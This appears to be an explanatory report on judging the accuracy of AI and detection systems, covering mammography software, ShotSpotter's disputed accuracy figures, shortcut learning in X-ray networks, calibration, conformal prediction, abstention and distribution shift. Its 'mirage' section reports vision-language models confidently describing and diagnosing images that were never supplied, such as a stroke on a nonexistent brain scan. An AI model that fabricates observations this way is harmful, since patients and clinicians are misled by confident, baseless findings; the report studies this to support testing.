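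Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, gave Norwegian radiologists the later diagnostic images and the biopsy site, so they knew where to look. The radiologists judged that 17% of 46 interval cancers were obvious on the screening images, 41% showed nothing that warranted a recall, and the rest showed faint or non-specific signs. The paper cites a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers that readers had missed ranged from 4% to 40%, depending on how the reviewers worked.

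They also checked where the software, Transpara, had put its marks. It gave 27 of the 46 cancers an intermediate or high score but marked the right place in only 16. It correctly marked one of the 19 cancers in the group with nothing to warrant a recall. A study that counts any high score as a detection would therefore overstate what the software found. A randomised trial can avoid classifying individual cancers by comparing how many interval cancers occur with and without the software.

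### Gunshots that leave no trace

An interval cancer is eventually diagnosed, but a suspected gunshot may never be confirmed or ruled out. ShotSpotter, used by many US police forces, listens for gunfire through sensors spread across a neighbourhood. An algorithm picks out possible gunshots and locates them from the time and direction at which the sound reaches different sensors. An employee of the vendor then listens to the recording, examines the waveform and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. If officers find nothing, the noise may have been a firework, or someone may have fired a gun and left.

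The vendor, SoundThinking, puts ShotSpotter's accuracy at 97%, citing Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which SoundThinking commissioned. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) and *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (New York City Comptroller, 2024) give very different figures, but the three reports are based on counts of different things.

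| Source | Alerts examined | What counts in the system's favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Analytics | 672,496 from all customers, 2019–2021 | No error that a customer reported and the vendor accepted | 97.7% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 50,176, January 2020 to May 2021 | Police recorded evidence of a gun crime | 9.1% |
| New York City Comptroller | 940, June 2023 | Physical evidence, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call | 13% |

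The vendor's figure counts an alert as correct unless a police customer complains. An officer who finds nothing cannot prove that nobody fired a gun, so has little reason to report an error. Edgeworth Analytics tested whether customers who rarely report errors inflate the figure, and found that excluding them lowered it by less than one percentage point. But that test only compares customers with one another, so it cannot reveal errors that none of them report. In New York, police classified 5% of the June 2023 alerts as unfounded, more than ten times the 0.36% of alerts that customers reported as false in the vendor's data.

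The public audits have the opposite weakness if readers take their figures as accuracy rates. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* correctly argues that a missing police report does not measure accuracy. New York's police make a similar objection and add that later evidence may confirm a shooting, but they do not record how often this happens. In Chicago, police had recorded an outcome for only 41,830 of the 50,176 alerts. Counting just those alerts raises the result from 9.1% to 10.9%.

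In New York, officers confirmed 122 of the 940 gunshot alerts, judged 47 unfounded and could not settle the other 771. On these figures, the share of correct alerts is somewhere between 13%, if all 771 were false alarms, and 95%, if all were gunshots. Even 13% may be too high, because a 911 call counts as confirmation and the caller may have heard the same firework that triggered the alert.

Edgeworth Analytics also cites a Brookings Institution finding that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, which might explain why so many alerts have no matching 911 call. But that study measured gunfire with ShotSpotter's own data, so the figure cannot independently support the system's accuracy. If many of the alerts were false, the share of real gunfire that goes unreported would be lower.

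New York's contract with the vendor contains a further problem. It measures performance as

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

In Manhattan in January 2022, this came to 102 ÷ (102 + 18 + 2), or 84%, below the 90% target. If the company had sent another 100 alerts about fireworks, it would have met the target with 202 ÷ 222, or 91%. SoundThinking (2024) nevertheless describes the target as a 90% accuracy rate.

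Later reviews have not settled the matter. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) repeats the earlier audit's findings, and the office returned the contract on procedural grounds. According to TribLive, the Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that police response times were about 63% faster, with no surge in arrests and no significant fall in gun incidents. Faster responses may make a system worth having, but they do not show how many alerts are correct.

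*SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that the company has largely skipped the validation tests and error-rate analysis that a forensic method needs. One such test would be to fire guns and set off fireworks at known times and places without telling the reviewers. This would measure sensitivity and the false positive rate. The share of alerts that are correct would still depend on how common gunshots and similar noises are in each neighbourhood.

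### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Even a perfect reference standard shows only whether an answer is right. The system may have reached the right answer through a shortcut, such as relying on a quirk of one hospital's scanner, without detecting what it was meant to detect.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one showed pneumonia, but only about 1% from the other. Knowing the hospital was therefore enough to rank a patient with pneumonia above one without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half. Networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the image, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. The pneumonia network did worse at a third hospital,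 where identifying the hospital didn't help.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same weakness in networks that detected COVID-19. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the networks used differences between the collections, such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. They did well on new images from the same collections because those images had the same differences.

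Those networks are now old, but the problem lay in the data and could mislead a newer system trained on similar collections.

### Answering with no image

A vision-language model can use shortcuts in the question as well as the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the image. They call a reply a "mirage" if it describes an image nobody supplied and expresses no doubt about it.

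Researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what kind of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to models without images. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty, so a confident reply would have counted even if it described nothing. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common test instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

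The replies could be very specific. GPT-5 wrote a full report describing a nonexistent chest X-ray as normal, while Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke from a nonexistent brain scan. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, using a prompt that listed one attachment when there was none. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered normal results and refusals combined. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis. The models noticed missing images more often in their chat applications than through the programming interfaces used for the tests, but a line saying there was one attachment largely removed this advantage.

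In the next experiment, Asadi and colleagues tested models with and without images on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Four models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without images.

This ratio doesn't account for lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 63% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them. The paper also states that every model got more of its accuracy from answering without images than from adding them, but some of its later counts contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% correctly without images and 69% with them. It was clearly using the images, because it must have answered at least 380 of the 1,042 questions correctly with the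 image after failing them without it.

The researchers then trained a small text-only language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions and answers with the X-rays removed. These came from the public training set of ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of this kind. On questions held back for testing, the model beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

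A text-only model cannot see an X-ray, so the questions and answer choices must contain clues. Asadi and colleagues suggest that some of these clues arise when language models help write the questions. The small model outscored the radiologists after training on 100,000 questions in the same style, so the result is evidence about the benchmark rather than medical skill.

Benchmark designers often look for clues that give away an answer without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower when given these instructions than when it received the same questions with no warning that the image was missing. This check can therefore miss questions that a model can answer without the image.

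### Filtering the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. It gives every model in a comparison the questions without their images and discards each question that any model answers correctly. It then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. On three benchmarks, B-Clean removed about three-quarters of the questions. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

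The filter also discards questions that a model got right by luck. If three models each guessed independently among five choices, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if the text held no clues. The remaining questions are those that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeats its blind answers when it sees the images scores zero. This helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from random choice among five options. The researchers therefore advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

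The filter swapped only second and third place, and only on two of the three benchmarks. The gaps between those places were one or two percentage points on about 500 questions or fewer. Gemini 3 Pro remained first on all three.

### What happens inside the models

Testing a model without an image does not show whether it ignores an image that is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the reply without it stated that no image was visible.

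The researchers then trained simple classifiers called probes to recover these labels from the models' internal numbers. To limit clues from wording, they trained the probes on rephrasings of the same question about the same image that had received different labels. On a set of radiology questions, probes on one part of the models reached 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that saw only the text. Probes that used the difference between the two runs reached about 96–97%, but the researchers had also made the labels by comparing those runs, so some of that accuracy is built in.

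Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the other, it forms an internal stand-in for an image and answers as if it had seen a real one. Their evidence is that the signal was clearest on the radiology questions, whose short text contains few clues. If they are right, removing textual clues would prevent only the first kind of mirage.

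The paper presents this as a hypothesis. Its labels are a weak point because a model that properly examined a normal X-ray and answered "no" would count as mirage-like if it would also have guessed "no" without seeing the image. The probes showed a correlation, but nobody has yet altered the internal activity to see whether the answers change.

Neither study applies directly to systems built for a single task. Google's breast-screening software receives mammograms without a question, so any shortcut it uses must come from the images rather than from wording. The measured rates also do not apply to models released since. Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version can have a higher mirage rate than its predecessor, so a buyer has to test the version being sold.

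### Telling perception from guessing

The easiest test is to remove the image and compare the results. A trustworthy model should respond with a request for the missing image, and its benchmark accuracy should fall towards chance. When Nam and colleagues removed mammograms, MedGemma still assigned categories. The comparison can also be run while a system is in use. Asadi and colleagues report that a program that compared a heart-imaging system's answers with and without images cut the system's mirage rate to zero and preserved its diagnostic accuracy.

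A model can pass this test and still rely on the wrong part of the picture. Altering the relevant region is a stricter test. If a tester replaces a tumour with normal tissue, the model should stop reporting the tumour, but a similar change elsewhere should not affect its answer. The edit must leave no visible trace, or the model may react to the trace instead. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) applies this approach to open vision-language models, using everyday photographs. Its most detailed edits are mainly on one benchmark because altering individual objects, screening the results and verifying them by hand takes a lot of work.

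Testing a network on data where the shortcut is absent doesn't require editing the images. For the pneumonia network, that would mean measuring accuracy separately for each hospital, since knowing the hospital cannot help rank two patients from the same one. Differences between wards or scanners could still reveal the diagnosis, so the sick and healthy patients should also have been X-rayed on the same equipment. If the network is still accurate, that shortcut cannot explain its accuracy. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is harder to interpret because the patients and machines may also differ in other ways.

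## Calibration, prediction sets and abstention

Error rates describe how a system performs over many cases. Many systems also attach a number to each output, and a doctor who sees "0.9" beside a suspected tumour will probably read it as a 90% chance of a tumour. That reading may be correct, but the number alone doesn't show whether it is a probability or a score that only ranks cases by suspicion, like the one from Google's breast-screening software.

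### What calibration means

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its outputs turn out to be true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal definition:

P(output is correct | stated probability is p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Out of 100 outputs with a stated probability of 0.8, about 80 should therefore be correct.

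A calibrated system can still be useless. If eight in every 1,000 women at screening have cancer, a system that gives every woman a probability of 0.8% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a woman with an obvious mass the same probability as everyone else. A system can also separate women with cancer from those without it while being poorly calibrated. If it gives 20% to every woman with cancer and 10% to every woman without it, a threshold of 15% makes no errors, but the probabilities are badly wrong because every woman who receives 20% has cancer.

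Checking calibration means grouping outputs by their stated probability and counting how many were true. Here is an invented system with 1,000 outputs:

| Stated probability | Outputs | True | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. Points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Two of the three points here lie on it, and the third lies well below it, which indicates overconfidence. Real systems state many probabilities, so analysts first sort the outputs into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many outputs each bin holds.

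The most common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of outputs:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

For the invented system this is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.015. A vendor could truthfully advertise an average calibration error of 1.5 percentage points. But the outputs at 0.9 are the most likely to prompt action, and they are overconfident by 15 points. A clinic that operates only when the chance of disease is at least 80% would operate on all 100 patients with an output of 0.9, and 25 of them would not have the disease. If the clinic knew the true figure was 75%, it would not operate on any of them without further tests.

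The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, would expose the problem. It is less reliable when a bin holds few cases. If a calibrated system gave only ten outputs at 0.9, seven or fewer of them would be true about 7% of the time by luck. A result of 75 out of 100 is five standard errors below the expected 90, too far to attribute to luck.

Errors can also cancel inside a bin. If half the outputs near 0.65 are right 50% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites research showing that binning tends to underestimate the expected calibration error, and uses the Brier score as well.

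The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true output as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. A true output stated at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a false one adds 0.81. The invented system scores 0.147, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty = 0.002 − 0.071 + 0.216

The calibration term is the average squared gap (0.1 × 0.15²). Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies spread around the overall frequency of 31.5%, so it is higher when a system is better at telling true cases from false ones. Uncertainty is 0.315 × 0.685 and depends only on how common true cases are.

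A forecaster who said 31.5% every time would have a calibration error of zero, better than the invented system's 0.015. The forecaster's Brier score would be 0.216, much worse than the system's 0.147, because the forecasts have no resolution. The Brier score therefore distinguishes the useless forecaster from the system, but it is no better than calibration error for finding the dangerous group, whose overconfidence accounts for only 0.002 of the score. Anyone who acts on high-probability outputs needs to check the observed frequency among those outputs.

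### Temperature scaling

A network that chooses between several answers first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each one. It turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Three possible diagnoses with logits of 4, 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before this step. With T = 2, the three diagnoses get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The stated confidence in the first diagnosis falls, but it is still the most probable, so the network picks the same diagnosis and its accuracy does not change.

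Developers choose T using cases with known answers that the network did not train on. They try different values and keep the one that gives the known answers the highest probability overall (the lowest average of −log of the probability given to the correct answer). This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident network gets a T above 1.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for neural networks after finding that accurate networks of the time were systematically overconfident. They suggest this happens because a network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can still reduce its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% during this later phase, but the probabilities became less accurate. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs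 into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Those networks are now old, and later designs are calibrated differently. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found vision transformers, a newer type of network, to be better calibrated than convolutional networks.

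A single T also cannot correct every pattern of error. In the invented system, T = 2 would change 0.9 to the correct value, 0.75. But it would also change two correct values, 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.1 to 0.25, and the expected calibration error would rise from 0.015 to 0.105. A simpler method called histogram binning replaces the stated probability in each bin with the frequency observed there. It would change 0.9 to 0.75 and leave the other values unchanged, but it needs enough known cases in every bin.

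### When the labellers disagree

Temperature scaling treats the label on each calibration case as certain. If ten doctors label an image and the majority label is used, a 7–3 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Tao and colleagues show that this makes the fitted temperature too low. For the 7–3 image, fitting favours confidence near 100%, although only 70% of the doctors chose that label.

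They first demonstrated this with artificial data in which labellers split 70–30 on one of three clusters. Temperature scaling raised the calibration error from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against the label of a randomly chosen person, but a developer who checked only the majority labels would have reported an improvement, because the error against those labels fell from 3.3% to 1.1%.

The researchers then used 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 51 people. For one network, fitting T to the majority labels gave a value of 2.03 and left an error of 4.3% against individual labels. Fitting it to all the votes gave 3.18 and an error of 1.5%. More flexible corrections did not help when they were fitted to the majority labels, and a vision transformer had a similar problem to the older network.

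The remedy needed only one randomly chosen vote per photograph, which worked as well as all 51 because minority opinions still appear in the right proportion across the collection. A hospital with several readers for its calibration images should therefore keep each reader's answer as well as the consensus.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Dogah tested nine combinations of small models and data, and calibration on majority labels did worse in all of them. However, the Brier score differed by only 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs, compared with 0.045 to 0.134 for questions about the meaning of sentences, on which people disagree much more. Tao and colleagues also found a small effect on the photographs. Their Brier score improved only from 0.112 to 0.110, because the score squares errors, and an error of four percentage points squared is about 0.002. Medical images might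 show a larger effect, but their test on skin lesions cannot show how much real disagreement distorts confidence, because it used simulated dermatologists who agreed with the consensus 75% of the time on average.

The meaning of the corrected number also depends on the labels used for calibration. If 70% of dermatologists call a lesion melanoma, biopsies might find melanoma in 40% of such lesions, or in 95%. A system calibrated to the dermatologists' votes estimates the chance that another dermatologist would call the lesion melanoma. That is a reasonable target if no better reference standard exists, but developers should calibrate to biopsy results where they are available.

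### An "85% match" between two faces

A similarity score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance that two pictures show the same person.

The National Physical Laboratory's test of the police search software lets us estimate what some scores meant. In searches for people in the database, the right photograph scored between 0.80 and 0.85 about 1.6% of the time. In searches for people who were not in it, the highest-scoring photograph, necessarily a wrong one, fell in that range about 2.5% of the time. A score of 0.82 was therefore slightly more typical of a wrong match than of a right one, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. Between 0.85 and 0.90, the two shares were 5.5% and about 0.2%, a likelihood ratio of between 20 and 40. An officer who read scores of 0.82 and 0.87 as "82%" and "87%" would think the two matches were almost equally good.

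Those ratios apply to one version of one product, used with good photographs and a database of about 180,000 pictures. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) calls a similarity score on its own "not forensically meaningful" and describes how examiners convert it into a likelihood ratio.

Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024), in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, converted face recognition scores into likelihood ratios. The method requires a large collection of picture pairs that show the same person and another of pairs that show different people. The examiner runs both collections through the same software and fits a statistical model to the two sets of scores. The examiner then finds how probable the score in the case is under each model, divides the same-person probability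 by the different-person probability, and tests the whole procedure on further pairs with known answers.

The choice of pictures used to convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio affects the result. Faces in dark, blurred footage may all look fairly similar to the software, so a score that would be unusually high for two passport photographs may be ordinary there. Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues got better likelihood ratios from 20,000 images that shared attributes such as pose with the test pair than from 20,000 random ones. A 2025 NIST presentation on fingerprints describes the ratio as similarity divided by rarity and states that it should be based on the print in the case, not on averages. A conversion based on a general collection of faces only partly meets that standard.

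Examiners test such ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

The log-likelihood-ratio cost is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for a system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning no evidence either way. Misleading ratios raise it more the stronger they are. When the two people compared are different, any ratio above 1 wrongly favors a match. A ratio of 2 then contributes about 1.6 to the average, and a ratio of 1,000 contributes about 10.

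Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues tested face-recognition methods on 17 comparisons of police portraits with security footage, from a 2015 proficiency test for European forensic institutes. Their best combination of methods had a cost of 0.13, compared with about 0.46 for the 18 human participants. Another face-recognition model had a cost of 0.8, and a third was close to 1 and so provided almost no usable evidence. The 0.13 is probably too low, since it was the best result from many combinations that the researchers tried on the same 17 comparisons.

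To turn even a sound likelihood ratio into a probability, the examiner or court has to combine it with the starting odds. Those odds come from the other evidence in the case, which the software never receives.

### Conformal prediction

Calibration describes groups of outputs, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. Conformal prediction gives the doctor a prediction set, which is a list of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often such lists contain the right one. The guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities are not calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard method, which is easy to follow using an example with 99 cases and a target of 90%.

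To decide which diagnoses to list for a new patient, a system can use 99 skin lesions that have known diagnoses and played no part in training. It scores each lesion as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means the model did worse. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, the system lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%. For example, if the model gives a new lesion a 55% probability of being a mole, 35% of being melanoma and 10% of being something else, the system lists mole and melanoma. If the model gives mole a probability of 92%, the system lists only mole.

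The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, her result is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and whenever it is, her list includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor, although the lists are then longer.

This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines as the condition that reordering the cases leaves their joint probability unchanged. In practice, the new patient's data should not differ systematically from the calibration patients' data, so a new scanner or a different mix of patients can void the guarantee.

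The 90% is also an average over both the choice of calibration data and new patients (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). A hospital draws its 99 calibration cases only once, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the rate a user gets can be below the target. With 99 cases, the long-run rate varies from one draw to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one hospital might get 86% and another 94%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

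The average over patients hides a more serious problem. Suppose 95% of patients have a common condition and 5% a rare one. If the lists include the right diagnosis for 92% of the common cases and 52% of the rare ones, the overall rate is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%.

The guarantee holds even though the system misses almost half of the rare cases. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) gives the general rule that the shortfall in the rare group equals the surplus in the common group multiplied by the ratio of common to rare cases. Here, that is 2 points × 19 = 38 points. A barely noticeable surplus among common cases can therefore offset a very large shortfall among rare ones.

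In that paper's tests on molecules, the rate fell as low as 38.9% for the rare class, even though the 90% target was met overall. The same happens with medical images. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), lists for photographs of skin lesions included the right answer too often for ordinary moles and too rarely for every other class, including melanoma. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in predictions of Alzheimer's disease, where the rate for high-risk patients was lower than the average suggested.

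One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, using only calibration cases with that diagnosis. This guarantees that at least 90% of melanomas get a list that includes melanoma, which is closer to what a patient would want. Separate thresholds require more data, however. With fewer than nine melanomas to calibrate on, the only way to meet a 90% guarantee is to include melanoma in every list. The Alzheimer's researchers could not restore the target rate for their rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that methods for protecting subgroups often produce much longer lists, which are less informative.

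No refinement can extend the guarantee to every individual without further assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs of this, and *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the only general solution is to list every possible answer.

Long lists also make the 90% guarantee easy to misread. Suppose 20 of 100 patients get a list of every possible diagnosis, which always includes the right one, and the other 80 get a single diagnosis. If 90 of the 100 lists include the right diagnosis, then 70 of the 80 single diagnoses are correct, or 87.5%. A doctor who reads "90% guaranteed" as the chance that a single listed diagnosis is correct would overestimate that chance.

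Label quality also affects the reliability of prediction sets. Tao and colleagues cite a study of dermatology data in which sets calibrated on majority votes fell short of their target coverage by up to 10 percentage points when judged against the range of experts' opinions.

### Abstention

A list of every possible diagnosis gives the doctor no information, so the system might as well refer the case to a person. Systems that abstain do this explicitly, giving an answer only when their confidence is above a threshold.

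The best threshold depends on costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs E and a referral costs R, including any mistakes the person makes. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E, so the system should refer the case when

(1 − p) × E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R ÷ E.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should refer any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. The rule relies on the stated probability p matching how often the system is right. In the invented system with 1,000 outputs, the 100 stated at 0.9 would just meet the threshold, although only 75 of them are right.

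Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the answered cases and leaves more cases unanswered. Researchers plot the error rate against the share of cases answered, which they call coverage (this has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction set). Ortiz measured the curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 still frames from each video and stated its confidence along with its answer. The published rates imply these counts:

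| Confidence threshold | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Wrong among answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 70 (23.6%) | – |
| 0.54 | 292 | 66 (22.6%) | 4 of 4 |
| 0.71 | 191 | 18 (9.4%) | 52 of 105 (50%) |
| 0.92 | 52 | 1 (1.9%) | 69 of 244 (28%) |

A threshold of 0.71 cut the error rate by more than half and left about a third of the questions unanswered. With only 191 answers, the true error rate at that setting could be from about 5% to 14%. The threshold also gives only coarse control over how many questions are answered, because the model's stated confidence was usually one of a few round values such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Moving the threshold from 0.83 to 0.92 removed 137 answers at once, so a user could not have set a threshold that made the model answer 40% of the questions.

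Ortiz then gave the model six frames per video instead of up to 18. Average confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available information. That is too harsh, because the error rate also rose by only about four percentage points, and it stayed near 9% at the 0.71 threshold. A test in which the model saw only the first half of each video provides better evidence. Accuracy fell by five points, while confidence fell by one. Confidence in this test was calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the five options.

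Abstention can catch only errors that come with low confidence. For example, MedGemma output a confidence of about 95 out of 100 when it assigned categories to mammograms it had not been given, so a confidence threshold of 90 would probably have let most of those answers through.

The cases it does catch go to a person, whose cases are now harder on average than before. At a threshold of 0.71, half of the answers the model withheld would have been wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten of those it gave. Some of these questions may be easy for people, but where people and software find the same cases hard, a reader's usual error rate will underestimate how often they get these cases wrong. If the person got 20% of the 109 unanswered questions wrong, the person and the software together would make about 40 errors in 300 questions, or 13%. A hospital that reported only the software's 9.4%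 error rate would leave out more than half of those errors.

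## How accuracy changes when conditions change

Error rates, calibrated probabilities and coverage guarantees come from tests on a particular set of cases, and they apply to new cases only if those resemble the ones tested. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. Some shifts do no harm, but others can halve the share of true cases a system finds while its developers still report the earlier figure.

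### Three forms of shift

Here x is the input, such as a mammogram, and y is whether a claim about it is true, such as the claim that the woman has cancer. P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that the claim is true given the input. The same cases can also be described by the base rate P(y), which is how often the claim is true, and by P(x | y), which is how often each kind of input occurs when the claim is true and when it is false.

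In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. If the police move a camera from a sunny street to a dim one, grainy images of faces become more common. If a system had learned the correct probabilities for every possible image, its probabilities would still be correct, though it would make more mistakes because dim images carry less information. Real systems learn those probabilities well only for the kinds of image that were common in their training data.

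People are poor judges of which images the software will get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on photographs of objects with 65 combinations of distortion type and strength. The models usually did better than people on undistorted images, but people often did better when heavy blurring made the objects hard for people to recognise. Across most distortions, people also shared more of their mistakes with one another than with the models. Software may therefore fail on an image that looks acceptable to a radiologist or an officer.

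In label shift, the base rate P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become more or less common while patients who have it look the same as before. This also changes P(y | x), and Bayes' rule gives the exact change.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes for some other reason. Suppose a model uses brain scans to estimate the risk of a stroke within a year, and doctors then start giving high-risk patients a drug that halves the risk. These patients' scans look the same as before, so the model still estimates their risk at 20%, but only 10% of them now have a stroke.

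Nobody can detect a pure concept shift without new labels, which here record whether patients later had strokes. Until those labels arrive, an analyst has only the inputs and whatever the model computes from them. Because P(x) does not change in a pure concept shift, both have the same distribution as before, so no statistic calculated from them can reveal the shift.

Real changes often mix the three forms. A hospital that starts screening healthy people with software built for patients with symptoms will see fewer cancers, and those cancers will be smaller.

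### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the correction is simple:

correct odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Developers often train on collections in which half the cases are positive, because a model learns slowly from rare examples. Suppose such a system gives a case 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The base-rate odds were 1 to 1 in the collection and are 1 to 99 in a population where one person in a hundred has the condition. The corrected odds are therefore

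4 × (1 ÷ 99) = 4 to 99, a probability of 4 ÷ 103, or about 4%.

To mean an even chance in that population, the system would have to output 99%.

The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so a hospital can apply it without retraining the model. But it is valid only if the output was calibrated in the original collection and true cases look the same in both places. If early tumours receive that 80% output half as often as the advanced tumours in the collection did, while healthy people receive it as often as before, the correct probability is 2%.

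A new base rate does not directly affect sensitivity, so when sensitivity drops, something else has changed.

### Three figures for one company's face recognition

Essex Police has used Corsight's live facial recognition since August 2024. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, sets out the evidence the force relied on. In a US Department of Homeland Security test in September 2022, Corsight's software correctly identified 99.8% of people. In the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation, the figure was 89.3%. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system with paid actors for Essex Police and found a figure of 50.7%, according to Biometric Update.

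The two later tests differ in several ways:

| | Laboratory evaluation | Field test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 401 actors, extras and police cadets, about ten passes each | 188 actors |
| Setting | Video from London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Live deployment in Chelmsford, February 2025 |
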